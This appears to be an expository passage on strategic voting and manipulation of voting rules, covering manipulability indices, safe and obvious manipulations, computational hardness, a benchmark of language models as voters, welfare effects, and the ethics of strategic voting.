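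Both proofs look for profiles where three outcomes meet, as in our first plurality example, (abc, bac, cba). There, a wins, but voter 2 could make c win and voter 3 could make b win. Fixing voter 1's ballot leaves a two-voter rule with three possible winners and no dictator. By the original theorem, one of those two voters can manipulate it at some profile. The hard part is showing that profiles where three outcomes meet are common. Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, notes that classical proofs of the original theorem often follow long paths of profiles, and that the most general quantitative proof turns such arguments into counts using tools from Markov chain theory.

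All these bounds are *inverse-polynomial*, meaning that they shrink like one over a power of n and m rather than exponentially, but they can still be tiny. For plurality with four alternatives and 100 voters, we would have to change the winner at more than 40 per cent of profiles to get a strategy-proof rule. With ε = 0.4, Mossel and Rácz's formula guarantees that at least a share of 10⁻²⁷⁹ of all profiles is manipulable. Bednay and colleagues' figure for this case is 0.187. Mossel and Rácz say that their bounds are not tight and that they did not try to optimise them.

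Better proofs could raise these lower bounds, but the bounds would still fall as n grows, because plurality is far from every strategy-proof rule at any electorate size and its share of manipulable profiles shrinks like 1/√n. The theorems exclude a rule whose share of manipulable profiles shrinks exponentially fast, but they allow one under which a voter in a national election would almost never be able to gain by manipulating.

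### Are all rankings equally likely?

The counts and theorems above give every profile the same weight, as if each voter drew a ranking at random, an assumption called *impartial culture*. Friedgut and colleagues point out that no such theorem could hold for every pattern of preferences, because a society's preferences might always produce profiles where its rule is not manipulable. Nurmi considers the assumption the main obstacle to using the indices to choose a rule.

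In *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) object that impartial culture makes every large election nearly a tie. With 10,000 voters and three alternatives, each alternative gets about 3,333 first places on average, and the difference between two alternatives' totals has a standard deviation of only about 82 votes. Real elections are rarely so close. Pritchard and Wilson defend the model as a way to concentrate on the close contests where manipulation is easiest. They add that the manipulable elections in a more realistic population might not resemble those under impartial culture.

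Aleskerov, Ivanov and colleagues (2015) found lower indices for three alternatives and up to 10,000 voters under a different assumption, *impartial anonymous culture*. Under this assumption, every combination of totals for the m! rankings is equally likely, so lopsided electorates are more common. Nanson's rule was again the least manipulable, with instant runoff close behind, and plurality was the most manipulable.

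A small shared leaning among voters lowers the chance of manipulation much more. Suppose each of 10,000 voters has the ranking abc with probability 5 per cent and otherwise draws one of the six rankings at random. Then a expects 500 more first places than either rival, which is about six standard deviations of the difference. Under plurality, the chance that some single voter can change the winner falls from about 1.5 per cent without the leaning to less than one in a billion with it.

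### When groups can manipulate

Studies of real and spatial preference data mostly test whether a *group* of voters could gain by changing their ballots together. Green-Armytage and colleagues chose this test because single voters are rarely decisive in large elections. The resulting rates are at least as high as the Nitzan–Kelly index for the same preferences, and can be far higher.

A group of voters can sometimes gain when no single voter can, as in an election from Pritchard and Wilson. Two voters rank the candidates *acb*, two *abc*, three *bca* and one *cab*. Candidate *a* wins under Borda with nine points, against eight for *b* and seven for *c*. No single voter can gain, but if all three *bca* voters submit *cba*, the winner is *c* with ten points, whom they all prefer to *a*.

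The two measures can differ greatly, as the 5 per cent example shows. Under plurality, a single voter in that example almost never has an opportunity to manipulate, but a large group nearly always does. About 47.5 per cent of the voters prefer b to a, and if they all rank b first, they outvote the 36.7 per cent who rank a first.

Durand used this model in the 2026 study of coalitions, with θ as the probability that a voter has the favoured ranking for certain instead of drawing one at random. For plurality, there is a sharp threshold at

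θ = (m − 2)/(3m − 2),

which is 1/7 for three alternatives and 1/5 for four. As the electorate grows, the share of profiles that some coalition can manipulate approaches 1 below the threshold and 0 above it. With three alternatives, for example, the threshold is the point where the share of voters who prefer b to a, (1 − θ)/2, equals the share who rank a first, θ + (1 − θ)/3. For instant runoff, any positive θ is enough to make the share approach 0.

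Durand then compared the model with real preferences from Netflix and from FairVote, an American organisation that promotes ranked-choice voting. The rates of coalitional manipulation differed greatly between the two datasets, but the model predicted the order of the rules well in both. Its predictions were less precise for Bucklin's and Coombs' rules.

Green-Armytage and colleagues tested 54 rules in simulated elections with three candidates. They drew voters' preferences from two surveys, the two impartial cultures, and two spatial models, in which voters prefer candidates close to them. Apart from dictatorial rules, instant runoff and a variant that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one were the most resistant to manipulation by coalitions. The results varied little with the source of preferences. But Ivanov found that, in large electorates, instant runoff is more manipulable by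 single voters than Nanson's rule.

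## What must the manipulator know, and can she find the ballot?

To manipulate as the definition describes, a voter has to know all the other ballots. Theorists usually defend this assumption as a worst case. Berzi, Bubboloni and Gori (2025), in *Manipulation of positional social choice correspondences under incomplete information*, object that hardly anyone could get such detailed information, so a rule's failure to be strategy-proof may often matter little. But they also cite Nurmi's observation that a voter may be able to decide on a misreport with much less information, and that manipulability is a serious problem if that information is easy to get.

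In the three-voter plurality election, a mistake about one ballot can turn the gain into a loss. Voter 3 has the order cba, ties go to the alternative earliest in the alphabet, and she is considering ranking b first.

| First choices of the other two voters | Winner if she ranks c first | Winner if she ranks b first | Effect of the misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | a | b | one place better |
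| a and c | c | a | two places worse |
| b and c | c | b | one place worse |
| the same alternative twice | that alternative | that alternative | none |

She expects voter 1 to rank a first and voter 2 to rank b first. If one of them ranks c first instead, her misreport makes her favourite lose.

Suppose she is certain about voter 1 but thinks voter 2 will rank b first with probability p and c first with probability 1 − p. Let her utilities be 1 for c, 0.5 for b and 0 for a. Her expected utility is 1 − p if she votes truthfully and 0.5p if she misreports, so misreporting gives her more only if p is above two thirds.

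A voter who has no such probabilities, or who dislikes any risk, might ask a simpler question: could this misreport ever hurt me?

### Safe manipulations

Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, study voters who avoid all risk. Suppose voter i knows the ballots P_K of some of the other voters and treats every combination P_U of the remaining ballots as possible. If T is her truthful ballot, an untruthful ballot B is a *safe manipulation* when

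f(B, P_K, P_U) ≽ᵢ f(T, P_K, P_U) for every P_U,

and she strictly prefers the left side for at least one P_U. In other words, B never hurts her and sometimes helps. Bu, Song and Tao had earlier applied the same idea to methods for dividing a cake.

If voter 3 knows only one of the other ballots, she has no safe manipulation in the plurality election. Whatever the first choice on that ballot, the other voter's first choice could make ranking b first harmful. Ranking a first can never help her.

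With more voters, she can manipulate safely without knowing everything. Suppose there are five voters, her order is still cba, and she knows that one of the others will rank a first and two will rank b first. She knows nothing about the fifth voter.

| Fifth voter's first choice | Winner if she ranks c first | Winner if she ranks b first |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | b |
| b | b | b |
| c | b | b |

Her favourite cannot win, because even with the fifth voter's support it only ties with b and loses the tie-break. Ranking b first therefore cannot give her a worse result, and it prevents a from winning if the fifth voter ranks a first.

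If she knew only two of these ballots, one for a and one for b, the same misreport would be risky, because the other two voters might both rank c first. Then c would win with three votes if she voted truthfully, but if she ranked b first, b and c would tie on two votes each and b would win.

An accurate poll can also help a voter who knows no individual ballots, sometimes more than knowing several ballots would. Berzi and colleagues consider voters who know only what the outcome will be if they vote truthfully. Suppose voter 3 in the three-voter election knows from a reliable forecast that a will win if she ranks c first. By the first table, either one of the other voters ranks a first and the other ranks b first, or both rank a first. Ranking b first helps her in the first case and changes nothing in the second, so it is safe. Under any rule, a voter who knows that her truthful ballot will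 elect her last choice cannot do worse by misreporting.

### How many ballots must she know?

Hartman and colleagues use safe manipulations to define the *RAT-degree* of a voting rule, named after "risk-avoiding truthfulness". It is the smallest number k such that some voter who knows k other ballots can have a safe manipulation. If no such number exists, the degree is n, the number of voters. A rule has degree n exactly when it is strategy-proof.

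At the other end of the scale, a rule that elects the alternative at the bottom of voter 1's ballot has degree 0, because voter 1 can get her favourite by reversing her ranking, without knowing anything about the other voters.

If a safe manipulation can exist when the voter knows k ballots, one can also exist when she knows k + 1. The misreport helps in at least one situation she considers possible. If she learns one more ballot from that situation, the misreport still helps there, and it is still safe because the extra ballot only rules out possibilities.

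The degree is based on the k known ballots most convenient for the manipulator. In the five-voter plurality election, three known ballots were enough when they were for a, b and b. Three known ballots for a would have been useless, because a would already have a majority.

Hartman and colleagues calculated bounds for positional scoring rules with at least three alternatives. They left ties unbroken and assumed that a voter ranks a tie between two alternatives below a win for the one she prefers and above a win for the other. With large electorates, the degree always lies between roughly n/m and n/2. Plurality is at the top of this range, and *anti-plurality*, which elects the alternative with the fewest last places, is at the bottom. With 100 voters and five alternatives, the degree is 51 for plurality and between 19 and 21 for anti-plurality.

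An election with seven voters and three alternatives shows why anti-plurality does worse. Suppose the manipulator's order is abc, she knows that three other voters will rank c last, and ties go to the alternative earliest in the alphabet. At least three of the seven last places go to c, so a and b share at most four. One of them therefore has two or fewer, and c cannot win. Ranking c last gains her nothing, so she can safely submit acb. If two of the three unknown voters rank a last and one ranks b last, submitting acb changes the winner from b to a.

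Under plurality with the same tie-breaking, she would need to know four of the other six ballots. This follows from a more recent result about rules that use only first choices.

### Rules that depend only on first choices

A *tops-only* rule picks the winner from the voters' first choices alone, as plurality and the median rule do. Knowing another voter's ballot then means knowing only which alternative she names, which people often reveal in discussion before a vote. In *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (November 2026), Yoshimura worked out how much of this information a manipulator needs. The model allows any preferences with a single favourite, including those with ties lower down.

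The main theorem covers tops-only rules that have three or more alternatives, treat all voters alike, elect any alternative that everyone names, and never make a winner lose because another voter switches to it. Their RAT-degree is at most n/2, rounded up, and exactly that if the rule also elects any alternative that a majority names. Plurality with a tie-breaking order is such a rule, so one of the 303 Roman senators would have to know at least 152 other ballots before a misreport could be safe.

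The median rule is strategy-proof when preferences are single-peaked. Yoshimura drops that assumption and finds that, for odd n, a voter needs to know at least (n + 1)/2 other ballots to manipulate the rule.

Three voters each name one of the alternatives a, b and c, which lie on a line in that order, and the median is elected. If the others name b and c, a voter with the preference order acb gains by naming c instead of a, because the median moves from b to c. If the others name a and c, a truthful vote elects a, her favourite, while naming c elects c. She therefore needs to know both ballots, not just that one of them names c, to tell whether naming c helps her.

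In larger electorates, she can be sure that her favourite cannot win once she knows that a majority of the voters are on one side of it. If she knows fewer ballots, the remaining voters might all share her favourite, and her own vote might make it the median.

Yoshimura also gives a formula for the wider family of median rules. Each of these rules adds n − 1 fixed ballots to the n real ones and elects the median of them all. If ℓ of the fixed ballots are at the left end of the line and r are at the right end, the RAT-degree is

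1 + min(ℓ, r).

For odd n, the ordinary median rule has (n − 1)/2 fixed ballots at each end, and it is the only rule in the family whose degree reaches (n + 1)/2. The rule that elects the lowest reported peak has all its fixed ballots at the left end, so its degree is 1. Suppose a voter with the order cab knows that one other voter names b. The winner can then only be a or b. She prefers a to b, and she can guarantee that a wins by naming it, however many voters there are.

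A similar formula applies when a committee chooses a set of items and includes each item that at least q members name. The degree is the smaller of q and n − q + 1, calculated for the item that gives the lowest value. With nine members, the degree is 5 if every item needs a simple majority and 4 if every item needs six votes. If an item needs all nine votes, the degree is 1, because knowing one ballot against the item is enough to know that it will be excluded.

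These figures can contradict measures that count manipulable profiles. One rule keeps a status quo, z, unless every voter names the same alternative. Maus and colleagues proved in 2007 that, with strict preferences and more voters than alternatives, this rule has as few manipulable profiles as any tops-only rule that treats voters alike and lets every alternative win. Yet its RAT-degree is 1. If a voter ranks x first, y second and z last, and knows that one other voter names y, then she knows x cannot win. A truthful ballot gives her z, while naming y gives her either y or z.

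A high degree alone is also weak evidence that a rule is good. Yoshimura describes a rule for alternatives numbered 0, 1 and 2 that elects a unanimous first choice if there is one. Otherwise, it adds up the numbers the voters name and elects the remainder after division by 3. With four or more voters, its degree is n − 1. If the manipulator does not know even one of the other ballots, that ballot might make the other voters' total divisible by 3. Her own report would then decide the winner, and a lie would make her favourite lose. The rule is hard to manipulate safely because its results are close to arbitrary. It can also make a winner lose when another voter switches to it, which is why the upper limit does not apply.

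### Obvious manipulations

Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill proposed a test in 2020 for voters who consider only the best and worst winners each ballot could produce, given all the ways the others might vote. A misreport is an *obvious manipulation* if its worst possible winner is better for the voter than the worst possible winner under her truthful ballot, or if its best possible winner is better for her than the best possible winner under her truthful ballot.

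Plurality with three or more voters has no obvious manipulation. Whatever ballot one voter submits, the others can elect any alternative by all ranking it first, so each of her ballots has the same best and worst possible outcomes. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti note in *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) that many familiar rules are manipulable but not obviously so.

An obvious manipulation can be unsafe. Yoshimura gives an example with three voters in which b wins if anyone names it, a wins if nobody names b and at least two voters name a, and c wins otherwise. A voter with the order abc may get c if she is truthful, for instance when the other two both name c. Naming b guarantees her b, which improves her worst case. But the manipulation is not safe, because if the other two both name a, it replaces her favourite with her second choice. The status-quo rule has no obvious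 manipulations, but a voter who knows one ballot can have a safe one.

A manipulation is obvious in this sense when a voter can recognise it with very little understanding of the rule. She needs to know only which winners each ballot can lead to, not which combinations of other ballots produce them. Arribillaga and colleagues prove a version of this for groups. With at least three alternatives, a group's misreport is obvious exactly when it would still be a manipulation under every rule that gives the group's ballots the same possible winners.

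Under many rules, groups have obvious manipulations even though no single voter does. Suppose two of three voters in a plurality election have the orders bca and cba, and a wins ties. If both are truthful and the third voter names a, then a wins, which both like least. If both name b, then b wins whatever the third voter does. They need to know each other's preferences but nothing about the third voter. If a rule always elects a majority's first choice, no group smaller than half the electorate has an obvious manipulation. When the number of voters n is odd and there are at least three voters and three alternatives, the smallest group that has one contains (n + 1)/2 voters.

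### When like-minded voters have the same idea

In voting theory, the word "safe" can also refer to a different risk. In *Is it ever safe to vote strategically?* (2013), Slinko and White assume that the manipulator knows everyone's preferences and that voters with other preferences vote truthfully. She does not know how many of the voters who share her preference order will make the same misreport.

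They give an example with the Borda count, alphabetical tie-breaking and four voters, whose true orders are abc, abc, bca and cba.

| Ballots of the two abc voters | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc, abc | 4 | 5 | 3 | b |
| acb, abc | 4 | 4 | 4 | a |
| acb, acb | 4 | 3 | 5 | c |

Either abc voter can elect her favourite by burying b, but if both do it, they elect their last choice. Slinko and White call this *strategic overshooting*. *Undershooting* happens when too few voters join in and the result is worse for them than if all had been truthful. They call a strategic vote safe if the result is never worse for the like-minded voters than truthful voting, however many of them cast it.

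A vote can be safe in one sense and unsafe in the other. In the Borda example, a voter who knows that the other three will be truthful faces no risk in Hartman and colleagues' sense, because she knows every other ballot. But her vote is unsafe in Slinko and White's sense, because the other abc voter may cast the same untruthful ballot. Voter 3 in the plurality example has no like-minded voters, so her misreport is safe in Slinko and White's sense, but it is risky if she is unsure about even one of the other ballots.

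In a large election, many people will usually share the manipulator's preferences, and if the rule treats voters alike, they can manipulate it in the same way she can. This is not always dangerous. Slinko and White mention the American presidential election of 2000, in which George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes while 97,488 people there voted for Ralph Nader. A voter who preferred Nader to Al Gore and Gore to Bush could safely vote for Gore however many others did the same, but too few did so for Gore to win.

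Slinko and White also strengthened the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. They proved that under every rule the theorem shows to be manipulable, a single voter can gain at some profile by a misreport that is also safe in their sense. Uncertainty about like-minded voters therefore cannot remove every opportunity to manipulate.

### Finding the ballot

Suppose now that the manipulator knows all the other ballots and only has to work out her own. The *manipulation problem*, as Conitzer and Walsh state it, is to decide, given the other voters' ballots and an alternative x, whether some ballot for the manipulator would make x win. She can solve this for her favourite, then her second choice, and so on, until she finds the best winner she can get.

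Trying every ballot is practical when there are few alternatives. With four there are only 24 ballots, but with twenty there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick found a much faster method in 1989 for rules that meet their score condition, which include plurality, Borda, Copeland and maximin:

1. Put x first.
2. For the next place, look for a remaining alternative that would not beat x if it stood there.
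3. If there is one, put it there and go on to the next place. If there is none, x cannot win.

The manipulator can calculate the score needed for the check in the second step before she has filled the lower places, because an alternative's score depends on which alternatives are below it on the ballot, but not on their order.

In the four-alternative Borda election, the other twelve voters give 5 points to a, 15 to b, 25 to c and 27 to d. Voter 1's order is abcd, so she first tries to elect a.

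| Target | Its total if first | Second place (2 points) | Third place (1 point) | Last place (0 points) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | b would have 17, c 27, d 29 | – | – | impossible |
| b | 18 | a has 7 | c would have 26, d 28 | – | impossible |
| c | 28 | a has 7 | b has 16 | d has 27 | c wins with cabd |

The method finds the same ballot, cabd, that elected c before.

Under the score condition, if no alternative fits the next place, then no successful ballot exists, whatever choices were made earlier. To see why, suppose a successful ballot does exist, and let y be the alternative ranked highest on it among those not yet placed. That ballot ranks all the other unplaced alternatives below y, so putting y in the next free place puts nothing new below it, and its score is no higher than on the successful ballot. The target x is first, so its score is no lower than on that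 ballot. Hence y does not beat x, and y can take the next place.

With twenty alternatives, this takes at most 190 checks for each target, or 3,800 in all.

### Rules for which the problem is hard

The greedy method fails under instant runoff, which does not meet the score condition. It would begin by putting the manipulator's favourite, a, first, but in the thirteen-voter pushover election she could elect a only by ranking b first.

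John Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that the manipulation problem for instant runoff is NP-hard. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues proved the same for Nanson's rule and Baldwin's rule in *Complexity of and Algorithms for the Manipulation of Borda, Nanson's and Baldwin's* (2014). Baldwin's rule repeatedly removes the alternative with the lowest Borda score. They also proved that manipulating Borda, which is easy for one voter, is NP-hard for two who work together. Both manipulators put x first, and must then arrange the other alternatives so that their combined points don't lift any rival above x.

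| Rule | One manipulator | Two manipulators |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Easy | Easy |
| Borda, maximin, Black | Easy | NP-hard |
| Instant runoff, Nanson, Baldwin, ranked pairs | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Ranked pairs accepts head-to-head victories from largest to smallest, skipping any that contradict those already accepted, and elects the alternative at the top of the resulting order.

Small details of a rule can determine how hard it is to manipulate. Manipulating Copeland's rule is easy when a fixed order breaks ties, but NP-hard when ties go to the alternative whose defeated rivals have the highest total Copeland score. Some researchers have deliberately made rules harder to manipulate, for example by adding a preliminary round in which alternatives meet in pairs and the loser of each pair drops out.

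Whether NP-hard problems have efficient general solutions depends on P versus NP, which is still open. The stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis implied that many of these problems need exponential time, but OpenAI proved it false in October 2026, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported in their blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

### Why hardness protects little

NP-hardness describes how the work grows in the worst cases as the number of alternatives rises without limit, but most elections have few alternatives. If four candidates stand under instant runoff, the manipulator can try all 24 ballots, so NP-hardness gives no protection.

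Even with many alternatives, she can search much faster than by trying every ballot. Conitzer and Walsh describe an algorithm for instant runoff whose running time grows roughly as n × 1.62ᵐ. With twenty alternatives, 1.62ᵐ is about 15,500, while there are 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible ballots. In Walsh's experiments, the algorithm often found manipulations quickly with hundreds of alternatives.

The cases that make a problem NP-hard may also be unlike those a voter would meet. Manipulating Borda as a coalition is NP-hard, but when Davies and colleagues tested simple methods for doing it, the methods found an optimal manipulation in 99 per cent of cases. The same approach was much less successful for Baldwin's and Nanson's rules, so some rules may be harder to manipulate in practice too. But this result applies only to the methods tested, and a better method could succeed more often on these rules.

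Real preferences can make the manipulator's task even easier. Conitzer and Walsh report that the manipulation problem is often no longer hard when preferences are single-peaked.

Full information is a cautious assumption for a hardness result, because a problem that is hard when the manipulator knows every ballot remains hard when she has only probabilities. It is a generous assumption for the greedy method, though, because she can't do the calculation without the point totals from the other ballots. Voter 1 can use the method to arrive at cabd because she knows that d leads c by exactly two points before she votes.

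### Language models as voters

A voter can also fail to find a profitable misreport because she reasons badly, even when the problem is small and she has all the information. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether language models can find one. In each question, the model receives a preference order, the ballots of four other voters, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order, and must submit a ballot. A program tries every possible ballot, at most 120 rankings, and records which ones are profitable and which lead to the best winner the model can obtain.

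The test has 600 elections with three, four or five alternatives, divided equally among plurality, Borda, approval voting, instant runoff and Copeland's rule. The model's voter can gain by misreporting in only half of them, so that a model that always misreports does not look skilful. The model receives each election with four different instructions: to vote by its true preferences, to get the best winner it can, to remember that honest voting is important, or to act as an expert in voting theory who finds the best ballot.

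The paper specifies a trial of four language models, with 9,600 answers in all, but reports no results from them. It reports only what three simple strategies would achieve, so it does not show how often models find a profitable misreport. In elections where a gain is possible, a voter who always votes truthfully never finds one, while the exhaustive program always does, with an average gain of 1.26 positions. A ballot chosen at random succeeds 22 per cent of the time, with large differences between rules.

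| Rule | Random ballots that gain, when a gain is possible |
|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 29.9% |
| Plurality | 26.9% |
| Copeland | 21.7% |
| Approval | 18.7% |
| Borda | 12.8% |

Of these five rules, only instant runoff is NP-hard for a single voter to manipulate, yet here it is the easiest to manipulate by luck. Computational hardness doesn't affect the result because there are at most five alternatives.

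The approval figures depend on which ballot counts as truthful. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues define the truthful ballot as the one that approves the top half of the voter's ranking, rounded up. With three alternatives, a voter with the order abc is then truthful if she approves a and b, and she manipulates if she approves only a. Both ballots are sincere in Brams and Fishburn's sense. A fully informed voter never needs an insincere ballot, so a model could score perfectly on the approval questions without ever casting one.

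Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate eight voting methods in elections with 5 to 21 voters and three to six candidates. The networks had varying amounts of information about the other ballots. When that information was limited, they learned to manipulate Borda more easily than instant runoff, the reverse of the order for random ballots. This is probably because the usual Borda tactic, ranking the better of two leading candidates first and the other last, does not depend on the exact totals. Under instant runoff, the right ballot depends on who drops out in each round, and a voter who is slightly wrong about the counts can get that order wrong.

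## Who loses when the manipulator gains?

When a misreport changes the winner from x to y, every voter who truly prefers y to x gains and every voter who truly prefers x to y loses. Rankings contain no ties, so everyone is affected. The numbers of voters who gain and lose are therefore the vote totals y and x would get in a head-to-head vote under true preferences. The table shows these numbers for six of the earlier elections, and its last column gives the total places gained by voters minus the total places lost.

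| Election | Winner changes | Better off | Worse off | Net places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, 3 voters | a to b | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Borda or instant runoff, 13 voters, four alternatives | d to c | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Instant runoff, 13 voters, three alternatives | c to a | 6 | 7 | +5 |
| Copeland, 3 voters | c to a | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Copeland, 7 voters | e to d | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| Amendment procedure, 3 voters | c to d | 1 | 2 | 0 |

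The manipulator always gains, but a majority of voters may either gain with her or lose. If the truthful winner is a Condorcet winner, as c is in the three-voter Copeland election, a majority must lose.

A manipulation can leave most voters worse off even when the net change in places is positive, and the reverse is also possible. In the three-alternative runoff, six voters get their first choice instead of their last, while the other seven each get an outcome one place lower, for a net gain of five places. In the four-alternative election, most voters gain but the net change is negative. Under the Borda count, the net change can never be positive, because the truthful winner is by definition an alternative with the highest Borda score.

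Another voter can lose more places than the manipulator gains, and *Losses due to manipulation of social choice rules* (Campbell and Kelly, 2010) studies such losses. In the four-alternative election, voter 1 gains one place while the voter with the order dabc loses three, from first choice to last. Under Borda with four alternatives, a manipulator can never gain three places, but she can still make another voter lose three.

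### How many voters can one misreport harm?

When one of n voters manipulates, at most n − 1 voters can lose, because the manipulator gains. *Breadth of loss due to manipulation* (Campbell and Kelly, 2014) shows that for every k from 1 to n − 1, there is a rule that treats all voters alike under which a manipulation can harm k voters but no more. The same is true of rules that treat all alternatives alike, so neither requirement lowers the limit of n − 1.

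For rules that satisfy the Pareto criterion (efficiency) and select the majority winner when there is one, they give (n − 1)/2 as the largest number of voters harmed. This is hard to reconcile with the examples here. Copeland's rule is efficient and elects every Condorcet winner, but the misreport in the table harms two of the three voters, while the formula allows only one. If "majority winner" means an alternative that more than half the voters rank first, plurality is also a counterexample. The figure presumably depends on a narrower condition.

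When the 303 Roman senators split into three equal parties, one senator who prefers death to banishment and banishment to acquittal can rank banishment first and so elect it instead of acquittal. If the other hundred who want death also prefer banishment to acquittal, 202 senators gain and 101 lose. If those hundred prefer acquittal to banishment, 102 gain and 201 lose.

With three alternatives, between one third and two thirds of voters gain when someone manipulates plurality. At least a third of voters rank the truthful winner first, and they all lose when it is replaced. The new winner gets at least a third of the votes after the misreport, and everyone who votes for it gains, including the manipulator. Demeze, Moyouwou and Pongou (2016), in *The Welfare Economics of Tactical Voting in Democracies*, report that Moyouwou and Pongou had found the same range for Borda in large electorates.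 Under anti-plurality, the share who gain can be anything from almost nobody to everybody.

### When everyone gains

Manipulation under anti-plurality can benefit every voter. In the earlier example, all voters submit abc and ties go to b, so b wins. If any one voter moves b to the bottom, a wins instead, and all the voters prefer a to b.

Campbell and Kelly say that a rule has *universally beneficial manipulation* if everyone gains whenever anyone manipulates. Anti-plurality lacks this property. If one of those voters had the order bac, the same misreport would still elect a, and that voter would lose.

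Under a strategy-proof rule, a manipulator's gain never harms another voter, because no one can gain by manipulating. A manipulable rule can also have this property, though the simplest example is peculiar. It elects a if every ballot ranks a above b, except when all the ballots are abc, and elects b in every other case. A voter can gain only when all voters have the order abc. In that case b wins, and any voter who submits acb instead changes the winner to a, which everyone prefers.

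A rule like this must be inefficient. If everyone gains from a misreport, everyone prefers the new winner to the truthful one. An efficient rule never elects an alternative when everyone prefers another, so an efficient rule with the property cannot be manipulated. If three or more alternatives can win, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then implies that the rule is a dictatorship.

Inefficient rules are almost as restricted if manipulation must never harm another voter. At a profile where no alternative is unanimously preferred to another, any change of winner harms somebody, so such a rule cannot be manipulable there. Campbell and Kelly's theorem then implies that one voter dictates the result at all profiles of this kind, provided there are at least three voters and at least three alternatives each win at some of these profiles. With ten voters and three alternatives, these profiles make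 up more than 99 per cent of the total.

### Does misreporting lower welfare?

In most elections some voters gain and others lose, so judging the overall effect requires a way to weigh the gains against the losses. Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka (2022), in *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules*, used three measures based on the Borda points each voter gives the winner, all on a scale from 0 to 100. *Borda welfare* is the average, *Rawls welfare* depends only on the unhappiest voter, and *Nash welfare* is the nth root of the product of the voters' points, where n is the number of voters. In the three-voter plurality election, the change from a to b raises Borda welfare from 50 to 67, Rawls welfare from 0 to 50 and Nash welfare from 0 to 63.

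That example is unusual. Ianovski and colleagues simulated elections under 15 scoring rules, mostly with ten voters and between 3 and 100 candidates, drawing 10,000 profiles for each setting. One voter knew all the ballots and cast the untruthful ballot that was best for her, while everyone else voted truthfully. Welfare almost always fell, and it fell most under rules that penalize low places heavily, since a single last-place ranking can then defeat a candidate whom the other voters like. Plurality was one of the few rules under which the manipulator consistently raised welfare, but welfare under plurality was still usually the lowest of all the rules.

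The design suits a small panel of judges or a hiring committee, where one member can find out how colleagues will vote. It applies less well to large elections, where many people vote strategically based on rough information.

In *Bayesian Vote Manipulation*, Lu, Tang and colleagues assumed that the manipulators knew less. Ten manipulators wanted to elect a particular candidate under Borda and had only a probability model of the honest voters' preferences. In one test, they fitted the model to ballots from the nine-candidate race in Dublin West in the 2002 Irish election. They computed the manipulators' best strategy from 500 simulated elections and tried it on 1,000 samples of real ballots. The manipulators often succeeded when their candidate was already one of the two most popular. The average welfare loss was never much above 3 per cent, and it fell quickly as the number of honest voters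 rose from 100 to 1,000.

Artificial electorates with six candidates gave similar results. In the worst case, with 100 honest voters, manipulation succeeded 68 per cent of the time and the average loss was 4 per cent. With 500 honest voters, it succeeded 8 per cent of the time and the average loss was about 0.1 per cent. Lu and colleagues explain that manipulators can usually elect only a candidate who was already close to winning and therefore has broad support.

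These percentages average over failed and successful attempts, so the 4 per cent corresponds to a loss of up to about 6 per cent when the manipulation works. Welfare here means the honest voters' Borda points, which the rule itself maximises, so the test could show a loss but never an improvement. A small overall loss can also include large losses for individual voters. In the four-alternative election of Berker and colleagues, voter 1's misreport makes the other twelve voters lose 2 of d's 27 points, about 7 per cent, and one of those twelve gets her last choice instead of her first.

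Aki Lehtinen's simulations, which Ianovski and colleagues summarise, gave the opposite result. All the voters were strategic, had utilities for three candidates, and received imprecise information about each candidate's support. Strategic voting made the candidate with the highest total utility more likely to win under Borda, plurality and a sequential majority procedure. Under plurality the chance rose from about 35 per cent to as much as 95 per cent in the most favourable conditions. This happens because a voter who strongly prefers a to b has more reason to misreport in a's favour than one who barely prefers a, so misreports carry some information about intensity that honest rankings leave out. Strategic voting also made a Condorcet winner less likely to be elected.

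Whether manipulation raises or lowers welfare therefore depends on whether one voter misreports or everyone does, and on whether welfare is measured in places or utilities. Chen and Yang's model of open primaries, also in Ianovski and colleagues' summary, illustrates the first point. Welfare is lowest when only the rival party's supporters vote strategically, to give their opponents an extreme candidate. If the party's own supporters respond by backing a moderate, welfare is higher than under honest voting.

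Demeze and colleagues count the voters who gain when manipulation ends in a *strong Nash equilibrium*, where no group of voters can all do better by changing their ballots together. This count uses no utilities. For large electorates and m candidates, they obtained these limits.

| Rule | Smallest share who gain | Largest share who gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, Borda | 1/2 | 1 − 1/m |
| Anti-plurality | 1/m | 1 |

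The lower limit for plurality holds because, if a majority preferred the truthful winner to the new one, its members could all vote for the truthful winner and bring it back. The senate election in which 201 lose is therefore not an equilibrium of this kind. These limits are not typical values, and they apply only where groups can coordinate this well.

### Is it wrong to vote strategically?

Manipulators have long been accused of dishonesty. Dowding and van Hees (2006), in *In Praise of Manipulation*, reply that many manipulators are honest about what they want. A Nader supporter who voted for Gore in 2000 was trying to elect Gore. They compare such a voter to someone who likes champagne but buys beer because champagne is too expensive, and who isn't lying about their tastes by doing so.

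They call a manipulation *sincere* if the voter, or group of voters, elects the best alternative within reach just by moving it to the top of the ballot. The ballot is still untruthful in the sense used so far. Voter 3 manipulates sincerely in the plurality election when she changes cba to bca to elect b. The voter who ranked b first in the instant runoff to elect a did not manipulate sincerely, and neither does a Borda voter who buries a rival.

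Dowding and van Hees prove that a rule never requires insincere manipulation exactly when it is *top-monotonic*. A rule is top-monotonic if a winner still wins when some voters move it to the top of their ballots, however they rearrange the rest. Plurality, for example, is top-monotonic. Under such a rule, if a group can elect y with some set of ballots, it also elects y by ranking y first.

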